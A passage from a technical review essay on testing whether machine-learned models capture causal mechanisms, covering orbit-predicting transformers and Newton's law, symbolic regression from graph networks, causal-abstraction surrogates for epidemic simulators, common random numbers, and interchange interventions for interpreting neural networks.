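Planetary states vary continuously, so for orbits the group measured how close two predictions were. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output to learn was a different random weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. If m_D(x) is the prediction for orbit x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the similarity of two orbits is

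I(x, x′) = −(average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²).

They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. If the transformer had relied on the state, it would have made similar predictions for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle did. But its predictions were often close for orbits in very different states and far apart for orbits in nearly the same state.

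The group's extra runs largely address the objection that the oracle had an unfair advantage. The motion of a planet that pulls on nothing else reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the original transformer could hardly have learned that part of the state. In the extra runs, the group trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. They also made the task easier by supplying two correct answers from every orbit and asking only for the rest. The results were still poor.

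### Five samples and five wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer could predict gravitational force. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the planet's mass from the problem. The transformer still predicted the forces poorly.

Next they fine-tuned the transformer on about 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fitted them. They did this separately for five random samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

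| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. The second formula can't vary by as much as a factor of two, but the simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and Newton's force changes by a factor of nearly 20,000 over that range. With an oracle that had access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search method did not cause the failure.

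Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This seems stronger than the evidence supports. All five samples came from the same pool of test orbits. If the predictions follow no short formula, a search for short formulas will return whichever one fits each sample best, so the result will change between samples. The experiment does show that the fine-tuned transformer doesn't apply Newton's law, but the transformer may not apply any law consistently enough to write down.

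For each of five solar systems, the group also gave three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 positions and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor. However, the group did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Legal moves without the board

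Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on two other systems with known rules, using five types of network. One system was the line of positions described above, with up to five positions. The other was Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing tiles on an 8 by 8 board. Each network learned from lists of moves that did not include the position or the state of the board.

After training, every network's top-ranked next move was legal 100% of the time on the five-position line and more than 99% in Othello. The networks did much less well on the probe. On the line, a transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, had 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training had 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game left R-IB about the same and lowered D-IB.

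The networks seem to have grouped boards by the moves they allow. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. In the probe, predictions for two different boards were also more alike if the boards allowed the same moves. This makes sense because the networks had been trained to predict the next move.

The networks can't have discarded the rest of the board, though, since a tile that doesn't affect this move may matter five moves later. Training on the game also helped with new questions. It raised the transformer's accuracy in judging whether black or white had more tiles from 75% to 96%. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the state. Across networks, the probe's scores correlated with performance on three such questions, though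 the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit result to how the transformer received its data. When a network treats 7,000 bins as tokens, each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so nothing in the untrained network connects bins 3,000 and 3,001, even though they are neighbours in space.

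To test whether training had made the connection, the group used a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that matches some quantity of interest. Unlike the inductive bias probe, it doesn't change the network. For the original transformer, the best weighted sum matched the bins' true positions with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can't work out the distances it needs to calculate an inverse-square force.

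In smaller experiments on sine waves, the quality of the learned map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V, roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

Giving the network the coordinates themselves avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the poor performance to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

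The improved network still relied on ellipses. With 100 past positions available, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which suggests that the network fits an ellipse to the past and continues along it. Newton's method needs only the last two positions:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the position, Δt the time step and a the acceleration due to gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where a = 1, with a time step of 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would carry on in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

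Liu and colleagues therefore limited the network to the last two positions, and it began to encode force.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Error over long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The ellipse network predicts better far into the future. This is probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out their errors, while a step-by-step calculation carries each error into the next step. Anyone who chose between the networks by predictive score would therefore discard the one that encodes force.

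In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that several world models can do equally well when there is only one task, and that a wider range of tasks would separate them. For example, continuing an ellipse predicts a planet's motion but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's laws apply to both.

This is a convincing account of why the original transformer had trouble with force, but it doesn't show that the remedy would work on the original problem. Liu and colleagues used one time step, one planet and a sun of fixed mass, whereas the stars' masses in the original data varied by up to a factor of ten. Measuring acceleration takes three positions, so a network limited to two couldn't infer a star's mass and therefore couldn't get the force right across those solar systems. Fixing the sun's mass also makes the result easier to achieve, because the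 force then depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input.

### Encoded and used

The two groups also used different evidence. Vafa and colleagues tested what the model does when it learns something new, whereas Liu and colleagues looked for force inside the network. A linear probe can show that force can be decoded from the network's activity, but not whether the network uses it to make predictions.

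Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. They considered three ways a network might calculate the next position and velocity. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current position and velocity by a 2 by 2 matrix, and is exact for any time step. A Taylor expansion approximates the answer by adding terms from successive derivatives, and a linear multistep method combines information from several earlier steps.

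Linear probes found traces of all three methods, with R² values of up to 0.84 for the matrix exponential, 0.67 for the Taylor expansion and 0.66 for the multistep method. The group then replaced part of the networks' activity with values reconstructed from one method's quantities. With values from the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other methods. Changing the time step in the reconstructed values also changed the predictions as expected.

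The traces of the other two methods were probably by-products, because probes found similar traces in artificial activity that Kantamneni and colleagues built from the matrix exponential alone. Their evidence is much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential accounted for at most 16% of the variation in a network's activity, compared with 78% without friction.

The R² of 0.999 for force could likewise reflect a by-product. As Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the traces of force grew stronger and those of the ellipse weaker. This supports their case, since one would expect it if the network had switched methods. But they did not alter the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

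Fine-tuning has its own weakness as a test, because it changes the network under study. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probes on the unchanged network. The probes recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even under conditions outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The deeper layers no longer encoded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

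Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, the original network predicted badly, but a fully fine-tuned version estimated the energy with an average error of 18%, so much of that success must have come from the fine-tuning.

Internò and colleagues conclude that the original transformer contained the knowledge and that the measurement destroyed it. They may be right, but people use large pretrained models mainly by adapting them to new tasks, so knowledge lost during adaptation is of little use. A correlation of 0.90 also leaves up to a fifth of the variation unexplained. The transformer probably contained a rough version of the force, which it did not apply when it learned a new task.

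### Predicting the effect of an action

None of these orbit experiments changes a planet's motion and then has the model predict what happens next. A sudden push halfway along the orbit would be a good test. Newton's law gives the new path from the first two positions after the push, while a model that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from before and after the push.

*Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) reports a test close to this. Its model learned from simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and the dwarf planet Ceres, and was then tested on the path of a device launched from the Earth's orbit at more than the Earth's speed. Most of the training orbits are nearly circular, so a planet's distance from the sun largely determines its speed. A faster launch breaks that link. The model predicted the new orbits correctly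 without containing Newton's laws of motion or gravity. However, it was helped considerably by using a general form of equation from which physicists derive laws of motion, in which each position depends on the two before it.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested responses to actions more systematically. They studied DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, three systems that learn to control a simulated environment by predicting how it will respond. The environments were deliberately simple: a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a jointed arm. Each system compresses what it observes into an internal state, and predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action.

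The researchers gave a system its starting observations and a sequence of random actions, and had it predict many steps ahead without seeing the results. They compared the internal state it predicted with the one it computed from what actually happened. They call the R² between these states "latent rollout consistency". Because the actions were random and did not depend on the situation, they come close to interventions in Woodward's sense.

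Systems often did well at the control task even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the correlation between task score and consistency was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and choose actions, and used only its predictions to plan. Versions that predicted well scored as well as before. Versions that learned from images had predicted the pendulum and the cart very badly, and their scores on those tasks fell sharply because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model of the environment.

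Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also showed that a probe can miss this kind of failure. They used the true simulator as the model and added noise to its predictions, leaving its encoding of the current state intact. Probes still recovered the state perfectly while predictions and task scores got worse. Consistency alone isn't sufficient either, because a system that gave every situation the same internal state would predict that state perfectly, so they also check how much of the true state the system encodes.

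### Extracting the law as a formula

If a network has learned a law, it should be possible to write the law down. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, did this with graph networks, whose structure resembles that of a force law. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second part turns the total into a prediction. They trained the networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles under various forces, without giving them the forces.

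They then checked whether the messages matched the true forces, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula for the messages. The search combines and mutates candidate formulas, and selects for those that gain a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the formula −184Δy/r² had an average error of 914. The slightly more complex formula −142m₂Δy/r³ had an error of 160. It has the right form because Δy/r gives the direction and the remaining 1/r² gives the strength.

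The results depended heavily on the size of the messages, as the table shows. The first two columns of results are for particles joined by springs in two dimensions, and the last covers eight simulations with four types of force.

| Messages | Held-out error | R² between messages and forces | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0 of 8 |
| As many numbers as dimensions | 0.046 | 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
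| 100 numbers, with a penalty on large values | 0.045 | 1.00 | 6 of 8 |

The three networks have almost the same held-out error, but the first network's messages bear no clear relation to the forces. Cranmer and colleagues explain that small messages help because each two-number message has to be the true force, perhaps rotated or stretched, if their sum is to give the right acceleration for any number of particles. A network with 100 numbers per message can spread the same information across them in many ways.

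The network is needed because searching for the whole formula at once is impractical. If each of two nested functions has a billion candidates, a direct search must consider 10¹⁸ combinations, but a network that separates the two functions reduces the search to two billion candidates.

A formula extracted from a network can be more accurate than the network outside the training range. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a simulation of dark matter to predict how dense the matter is around each clump from the properties of nearby clumps. They left the densest fifth of the data out of training. On the remaining data, the network had an average error of 0.063 and the extracted formula 0.081. On the excluded data, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.089.

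Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) and fitted the bodies' masses at the same time. The network's predicted accelerations were off by only about 0.2%, but when its predictions were fed back in as inputs, the orbits diverged from the true ones after several months. Symbolic regression on its force function returned Newton's law, and orbits calculated from the formula stayed accurate for longer. Refitting the masses using the formula reduced their average error from 9.1% to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others.

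Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they built Newton's second and third laws into the network and rotated the data at random so that no direction in space was special. The positions came from NASA's Horizons service, which fits a physical model, including gravity, to observations. The experiment shows that the method can recover a force law when the rest of mechanics is supplied. Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer none of this help, so the two results don't conflict.

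### From known laws to unknown ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers relied on the known law both to design the model and to recognize success. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because Newton's equation requires two, and they probed for force because they knew it mattered. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the true state before they could test for it. A biologist studying an unknown mechanism in a cell has no such law to rely on, and someone who didn't know Newton's law might mistake a formula as odd as cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for a discovery.

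Success on a known law therefore shows that a method can find a law of that kind when its built-in assumptions are correct. Failure is more informative. If a method cannot recover the law of gravity from 20 billion tokens of noiseless data, there is little reason to trust it to recover the mechanisms of a cell, at least until someone has found and fixed the cause, as Liu and colleagues tried to do.

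Known laws are probably most useful for measuring how often a method gives the wrong answer. The eight particle simulations show that a formula extracted from a graph network with large, unpenalized messages can't be trusted, however good the network's predictions are. Researchers can apply that result even when they don't know what the law should look like.

Nobody knew the correct dark-matter formula in advance, so Cranmer and colleagues could judge theirs only by its accuracy on the clumps they had left out. That accuracy is good evidence that the formula extrapolates, but all the clumps came from a single snapshot of one simulation, so the test doesn't show whether the formula would correctly predict the effect of changing a clump's neighbours. Researchers could test this by altering the simulation's starting conditions and running it again.

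## Running the same intervention on a simulator and its surrogate

If the target is a simulator, an experimenter can make the same change to the target and the surrogate, run both and compare the results. But a surrogate usually has fewer variables than its target, so the experimenter has to define what counts as the same change and the same result. For example, an epidemic simulator may track every person separately, while its surrogate tracks only how many are infected.

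### Causal abstraction

A surrogate is a causal abstraction of its target if the two agree after every matched pair of interventions. The definition uses two maps. The map τ (tau) turns a state of the target into a state of the surrogate, for example by counting infected people. The map ω (omega) turns an intervention on the target into an intervention on the surrogate. Let M be the simulator, M′ the surrogate, and ι (iota) any intervention from the set that matters to the user. If P(M_ι) is the probability distribution of the simulator's states after the intervention, the abstraction is exact when

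τ(P(M_ι)) = P(M′_ω(ι)) for every ι in the set.

We must get the same distribution whether we intervene on the simulator and then simplify the result (left) or simplify the intervention and then apply it to the surrogate (right). The map ω must also cover all the surrogate's interventions and preserve the order of interventions, so that adding a setting to an intervention never removes one from its translation.

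Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply this idea to surrogate modelling, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*. Their main example is an epidemic on a square grid, where each cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. An infected person recovers with probability β, and a recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ. If α = 0.2, a susceptible person with two infected neighbours has a 36% chance of catching the disease. A lockdown sets α to 0 for a few steps. τ counts the people in each state, and ω maps the lockdown to an intervention that sets the surrogate's own transmission rate to 0 for the same steps.

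Exact agreement is difficult because the counts leave out where people are. Suppose four people are infected and everybody else is susceptible. If the four form a 2 by 2 block, they have eight susceptible neighbours, and with α = 0.2 they infect 1.6 people on average in the next step. If they are far apart, they have sixteen susceptible neighbours and infect 3.2 on average. A surrogate given only the counts must predict the same number of new infections in both cases, so it can't be exact. During a lockdown the difference disappears, because nobody catches the disease in either case.

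### Surrogates trained with and without lockdowns

Dyer and colleagues therefore look for a surrogate with a small abstraction error, which they define as

the average, over interventions ι drawn from η, of d(τ(P(M_ι)), P(M′_ω(ι))).

The distribution η (eta) sets how often each intervention comes up, and d measures how far apart two distributions are. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the surrogate gives a low probability to outcomes that the simulator often produces. A surrogate is trained by drawing interventions from η, running the simulator and counting the people in each state, then adjusting the surrogate and ω together to make those counts more probable. The user chooses τ in advance, and a small neural network converts the simulator's three rates into rates for the surrogate.

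They tried three kinds of surrogate. One uses the standard equations for such an epidemic,

dS/dt = γR − αIS, dI/dt = αIS − βI, dR/dt = βI − γR,

where S, I and R are the susceptible, infected and recovered shares of the population. Another is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps. The third is a hybrid, in which a recurrent network corrects the output of the equations.

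The group trained each kind of surrogate on two sets of 1,000 simulator runs. Both sets varied the rates and the initial share of infected people, but only one included lockdowns, which began between steps 5 and 10 and lasted five steps. They call training on the set without lockdowns "observational" and training on the set with lockdowns "interventional". In a footnote to an earlier version, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (2023), they acknowledge that these names are inaccurate, because setting the rates is an intervention too. The table gives the median squared error over five repeats.

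| Surrogate | Lockdowns in training? | Error on tests with lockdowns | Error on tests without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | No | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| Equations | Yes | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Recurrent network | No | 4.94 | 0.29 |
| Recurrent network | Yes | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Hybrid | No | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Training on lockdowns reduced the recurrent network's error on the lockdown tests by a factor of 14 and the hybrid's by a factor of more than five. But on the tests without lockdowns, the surrogates trained without them did better in all three cases. Choosing between the surrogates with an ordinary held-out test would therefore have led to the wrong choice for planning a lockdown in each case.

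On runs without lockdowns, the errors of the recurrent network and the hybrid rose by about 40%, while the error of the equations more than quadrupled. Dyer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor, which is roughly fair for the network and the hybrid but not for the equations. The equations are probably too rigid to fit runs with and without lockdowns using a single translation of the rates.

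Some of the mistakes would have misled a policymaker. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. The recurrent network trained without them ranked "no lockdown" as the best policy in one of five repeats and never ranked it worst. No surrogate trained on lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best, although the equations did not rank it worst in two of five repeats. Dyer and colleagues suggest testing whether surrogates rank policies correctly, which seems sensible because policymakers often need the ranking.

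The benefit was smaller for two of the three surrogates in a second simulator. In this one, sheep eat grass, wolves eat sheep, and the intervention reintroduces bears, which eat both sheep and wolves. Including the bears in training halved the recurrent network's error and reduced the hybrid's by a fifth. The epidemic surrogates ran only about three times as fast as their simulator, so it takes about 1,500 uses to save as much time as 1,000 training runs take. With a slower simulator, it would probably take fewer uses.

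The comparison shows that training data should include the interventions one cares about. It doesn't show that the surrogates can predict the effect of a new kind of intervention, because the lockdowns in the test were of the same kind as those in training. A policy that halves transmission would be a harder test. These surrogates can't represent a policy that isolates one corner of the grid, because they have no variable for location.

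### Rare failures and omitted variables

A low average error can also hide large errors on some of the tested interventions. If the average is 0.1, a tenth of the interventions could each have an error of 1 while the rest have none. Using the largest error instead of the average would avoid this, but it makes training much harder.

Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how often large errors can occur, but the limit is very weak in their example. They can't calculate the simulator's true divergence from the surrogate, so they use a larger quantity that also includes the simulator's randomness. For the hybrid trained on lockdowns, this quantity is about 2,000, so the theorem doesn't limit how often divergences smaller than that size occur.

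*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways to score a simplified model, using ten simulated systems that each had an accepted explanation and deliberately broken alternatives. Scores based on outputs, sensitivity to inputs or shared information did not reliably separate the valid explanations from the broken ones. Only scores based on interventions did, and only when the interventions also covered the variables that the explanation left out. For example, if a simulator includes the weather and its surrogate doesn't, the tester should change the weather in the simulator and check that the surrogate's predictions still hold. Testing omitted variables matters even more when researchers apply causal abstraction to activations inside a neural network, since their explanations often leave out most of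 the network.

The group's own score, the Causal Abstraction Error, also accounts for the possibility that several interventions on the target correspond to one on the surrogate, as the clustered and scattered infections did. The tester samples at random from these interventions. The score passed every test and could stabilise after as few as 30 sampled interventions. These results are encouraging, but the systems were idealised and the group worked out each τ by hand.

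### Matching the random draws

Dyer and colleagues compare distributions, which tests interventional claims. A counterfactual test of a single run must also keep that run's chance events the same. A program determines chance events using a list of random-looking numbers, which it generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same list, but Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why reusing the seed often doesn't keep the chance events the same.

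Suppose a program decides whether each of two people catches a disease. Person 1 has a risk of 0.6, which a vaccine reduces to 0.3, and person 2 has a risk of 0.5. If the next number on the list is below a person's risk, that person is infected, and the program uses another number to choose their incubation time.

| Number on the list | Use without the vaccine | Use with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
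| 0.4 | Person 1 is infected | Person 1 is not infected |
| 0.7 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 is not infected |
| 0.2 | Person 2 is infected | Not used |

Vaccinating person 1 seems to have protected person 2, although neither can infect the other in this program. If the last two numbers were swapped, the vaccine would seem to have infected person 2.

The remedy is to calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that other events can't change it. The experimenter can then identify which people the vaccine helps. If person 1's number is below 0.3, they catch the disease with or without the vaccine. If it is between 0.3 and 0.6, they catch it only without the vaccine, and if it is higher, they don't catch it in either case. Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a check with a placebo, a simulated vaccine that does nothing. If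 the placebo changes any outcome, the numbers are misaligned, although an unchanged outcome doesn't prove that they are aligned.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as the same event in both runs. Suppose a patient's usual doctor is away in one run and a colleague takes the appointment. If events are labelled by appointment, the patient keeps the same random number. If they are labelled by patient and doctor, the colleague's visit gets a new number and has no matching event in the other run. Buffalo and colleagues argue that this choice is part of the scientific model and can't be automated.

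In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) measured how much aligned random numbers help. They simulated 100,000 people and a treatment package that prevents 60% of deaths from severe bleeding after childbirth. With 10% of mothers covered, aligned numbers gave the same precision as the usual matched-seed method with 38 times fewer runs. Misaligned numbers could make the treatment appear to increase deaths in a pair of runs, which never happened with aligned numbers.

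The advantage of aligning random numbers shrinks as the effects of an intervention spread. In a simulated HIV-prevention programme, alignment reduced the number of runs needed to measure infections averted by a factor of about 75 after three years, but only 1.4 after fifty. A few aligned pairs of runs still showed more infections with the programme than without it. The programme could have caused those increases within the simulation, because preventing one infection can change who later meets whom.

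A surrogate can be compared with its target run by run only if its input identifies the run to predict. The surrogates that Dyer and colleagues built make their own random draws, so they can't be compared this way. In *Trajectory-oriented optimization of stochastic epidemiological models*, Fadikar, Collier and colleagues (2023) instead give a Gaussian process the simulator's random seed as an input. The Gaussian process calculates the similarity of two runs from how close their settings are, and multiplies it by a number ρ between 0 and 1 if their seeds differ. It can therefore predict what a particular run would have done under a different transmission rate, and the experimenter can check the prediction by rerunning the simulator with the same seed and the new rate.

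Fadikar and colleagues used the method to find simulated runs that resembled Chicago's COVID-19 epidemic, not to test counterfactuals. *Staying on Track* (2025) applies the same kind of surrogate to an epidemic among 2,000 people on a grid. The surrogate can predict only the average behaviour for a seed that was not in its training data. It would also be less useful if the simulator's random numbers were misaligned, because two runs with the same seed might then have little in common.

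### Testing a change when the right answer is unknown

Sometimes the simulator is too slow to rerun many times, or is itself what needs testing. Even if nobody knows the correct output for a given input, people often know how changing the input should affect the output. Software engineers call a test of this relationship metamorphic. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same answer for x and π − x, whatever that answer is. Similarly, the hybrid surrogate that predicted more infections under lockdown could have been rejected without running the epidemic simulator, because a lockdown should not increase infections.

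In *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022) treat such tests as causal questions. The tester draws a diagram of which inputs should affect which outputs, and specifies an intervention and its expected effect. The diagram shows which other variables could distort the comparison, so the tester can often estimate the effect from old runs instead of doing new ones, though the estimate's accuracy depends on the diagram's.

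One of their cases is a program that draws random straight lines across a square window, dividing it into polygons. An input called the intensity controls how many lines the program draws. According to earlier work, doubling the intensity should multiply the number of polygons per unit area by four, whatever the size of the window. In a 10 by 10 window, doubling the intensity from 8 to 16 multiplied the number by 4.02. But in a 1 by 1 window, doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplied the number by only 2.59. Clark and colleagues found the same discrepancy by analysing 1,000 runs with randomly chosen inputs, a fifth of the data the conventional test needed.

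A failed test can mean that the program has a bug or that the tester's expectation is wrong. Clark and colleagues attribute this failure to the expectation, and the geometry supports them. If n lines cross a window and meet at c points inside it, they divide it into 1 + n + c polygons. Doubling the intensity doubles the average n and quadruples the average c, but the 1 stays the same. In the 1 by 1 window at intensity 1, the averages are n = 4 and c = 3.14, which makes 8.14 polygons. At intensity 2, the average should be 1 + 8 + 12.57 = 21.57 polygons, or 2.65 times as many, which is close to the measured 2.59. The rule that doubling the intensity quadruples the number of polygons is accurate only when crossings greatly outnumber lines. A surrogate that obeyed this rule everywhere would therefore pass the test without having captured the program's mechanism.

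### Instrumented data

A simulator can also be the standard for auditing a model trained on real observations. In *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, Wilke (2026) proposes attaching a runnable simulation to every example in a dataset. For a photograph of a metal bracket, the record would include the bracket's estimated shape, material and load, the calculated stress, and the checks engineers made on the calculation. It would also list factors outside the simulation that affect the photograph, such as lighting.

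An auditor could then ask what would happen to this bracket if it were made of stainless steel or carried twice the load. The solver, the program that calculates the physics, would produce each answer, and the auditor would compare it with the trained model's. The auditor couldn't make this comparison with an ordinary set of photographs, and could make it with an ordinary set of simulations only for brackets that somebody had chosen to simulate. Wilke suggests similar audits in medicine, materials science and weather forecasting.

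The proposal is a position paper that introduces no datasets or models and reports no audit of a trained model. Wilke demonstrated one step in earlier work, where a group of AI agents turned a single photograph into a simulation and an engineering report within minutes. A qualified person still has to approve each report. Wilke expects this checking to become more automatic as the system learns from experts' corrections, but has not shown that it will. The agents also estimate their own uncertainty, but nobody has yet calibrated those estimates against physical measurements.

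If the agents mistake aluminium for steel, even a perfect solver will compute every counterfactual for the wrong bracket. The solver may also give wrong answers for some interventions. Doubling a small load on a metal bracket doubles the stress, but a large enough load bends the bracket permanently, and a solver that assumes the metal always springs back will then be wrong. The audit would give a lower score to a trained model that had learned the true behaviour. Wilke lists both problems as risks, and adds that an auditor must filter out interventions that describe impossible objects.

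### Choosing the interventions

The same problem affects every surrogate that researchers validate only against a simulator. In the grid epidemic, a lockdown stops all transmission, an assumption Dyer and colleagues admit is crude. In a real lockdown, people still infect those they live with, and comparing the surrogate with the simulator could not reveal this error.

A government also can't set α directly. It can close schools or restrict travel, and somebody has to decide which settings of the simulator represent those actions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more generally that the theory of causal abstraction assumes we already know which actions count as interventions in the detailed model, but in most applications this is ambiguous at every level of detail. Neural networks are an exception because their structure specifies a causal model. Simulators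 seem to be an exception for the same reason, but only when the question is about the program and not the world.

Some simulators don't let the user try new interventions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives this as one reason to build surrogates that treat a group, such as a country, as a single decision-maker. One could then use the surrogate to predict how country A would respond to a new policy in country B, but if the simulator can't run that policy, nobody can check the prediction against the simulator. The paper's worked example, about countries that vote on pollution, is only a proof of concept.

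Someone has to choose η, the distribution that determines how much each intervention counts toward the average error. Dyer and colleagues see this as an advantage, because policymakers care more about some interventions than others. But if η gives an emergency measure little weight, a large error on that measure barely raises the average, so anyone who might use the measure should test it separately.

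## Intervening inside a neural network to test an account of it

A neural network is unusually easy to experiment on, because an experimenter can record every value it computes, overwrite any of them and let the computation continue. Making sense of so many values is hard, so researchers propose simpler accounts, such as "the network adds the first two numbers, then the third". Such an account is a surrogate for the network. To test it, researchers change values inside the network and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

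### Swapping values between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a test called an interchange intervention. Their example is a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The account to be tested is

S = x + y, output = S + z.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of units at location L holds S. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, then runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the values at L. Next, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the values at L with the recorded ones and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Making the same swap in the account changes S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so the account predicts 12. If the network also outputs 12, the account passes the test for this pair of inputs.

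This pair of inputs is a weak test, though, because each digit of the second is 3 larger than the matching digit of the first, so the prediction is 12 whichever two digits L adds. With (4, 9, 5) as the second input, the prediction is different for each choice of two digits.

| What L holds | Predicted output, values from (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output, values from (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 16 |
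| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the network's output matches the account's prediction. Inputs of three digits form a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test only a sample. The score needs a baseline, because an account no better than guessing would get about 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

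Interchange interventions can show that a network uses a value, which linear probes can't. Geiger and colleagues applied them to two language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and the researchers had a step-by-step logical procedure for finding the answer. One model was based on BERT, an early transformer, and the other was an LSTM. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples the BERT model scored 88% and the LSTM 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the logical procedure and that the LSTM did not. This fits the difference in their scores, but two models are too few to establish that following the procedure caused the better performance.

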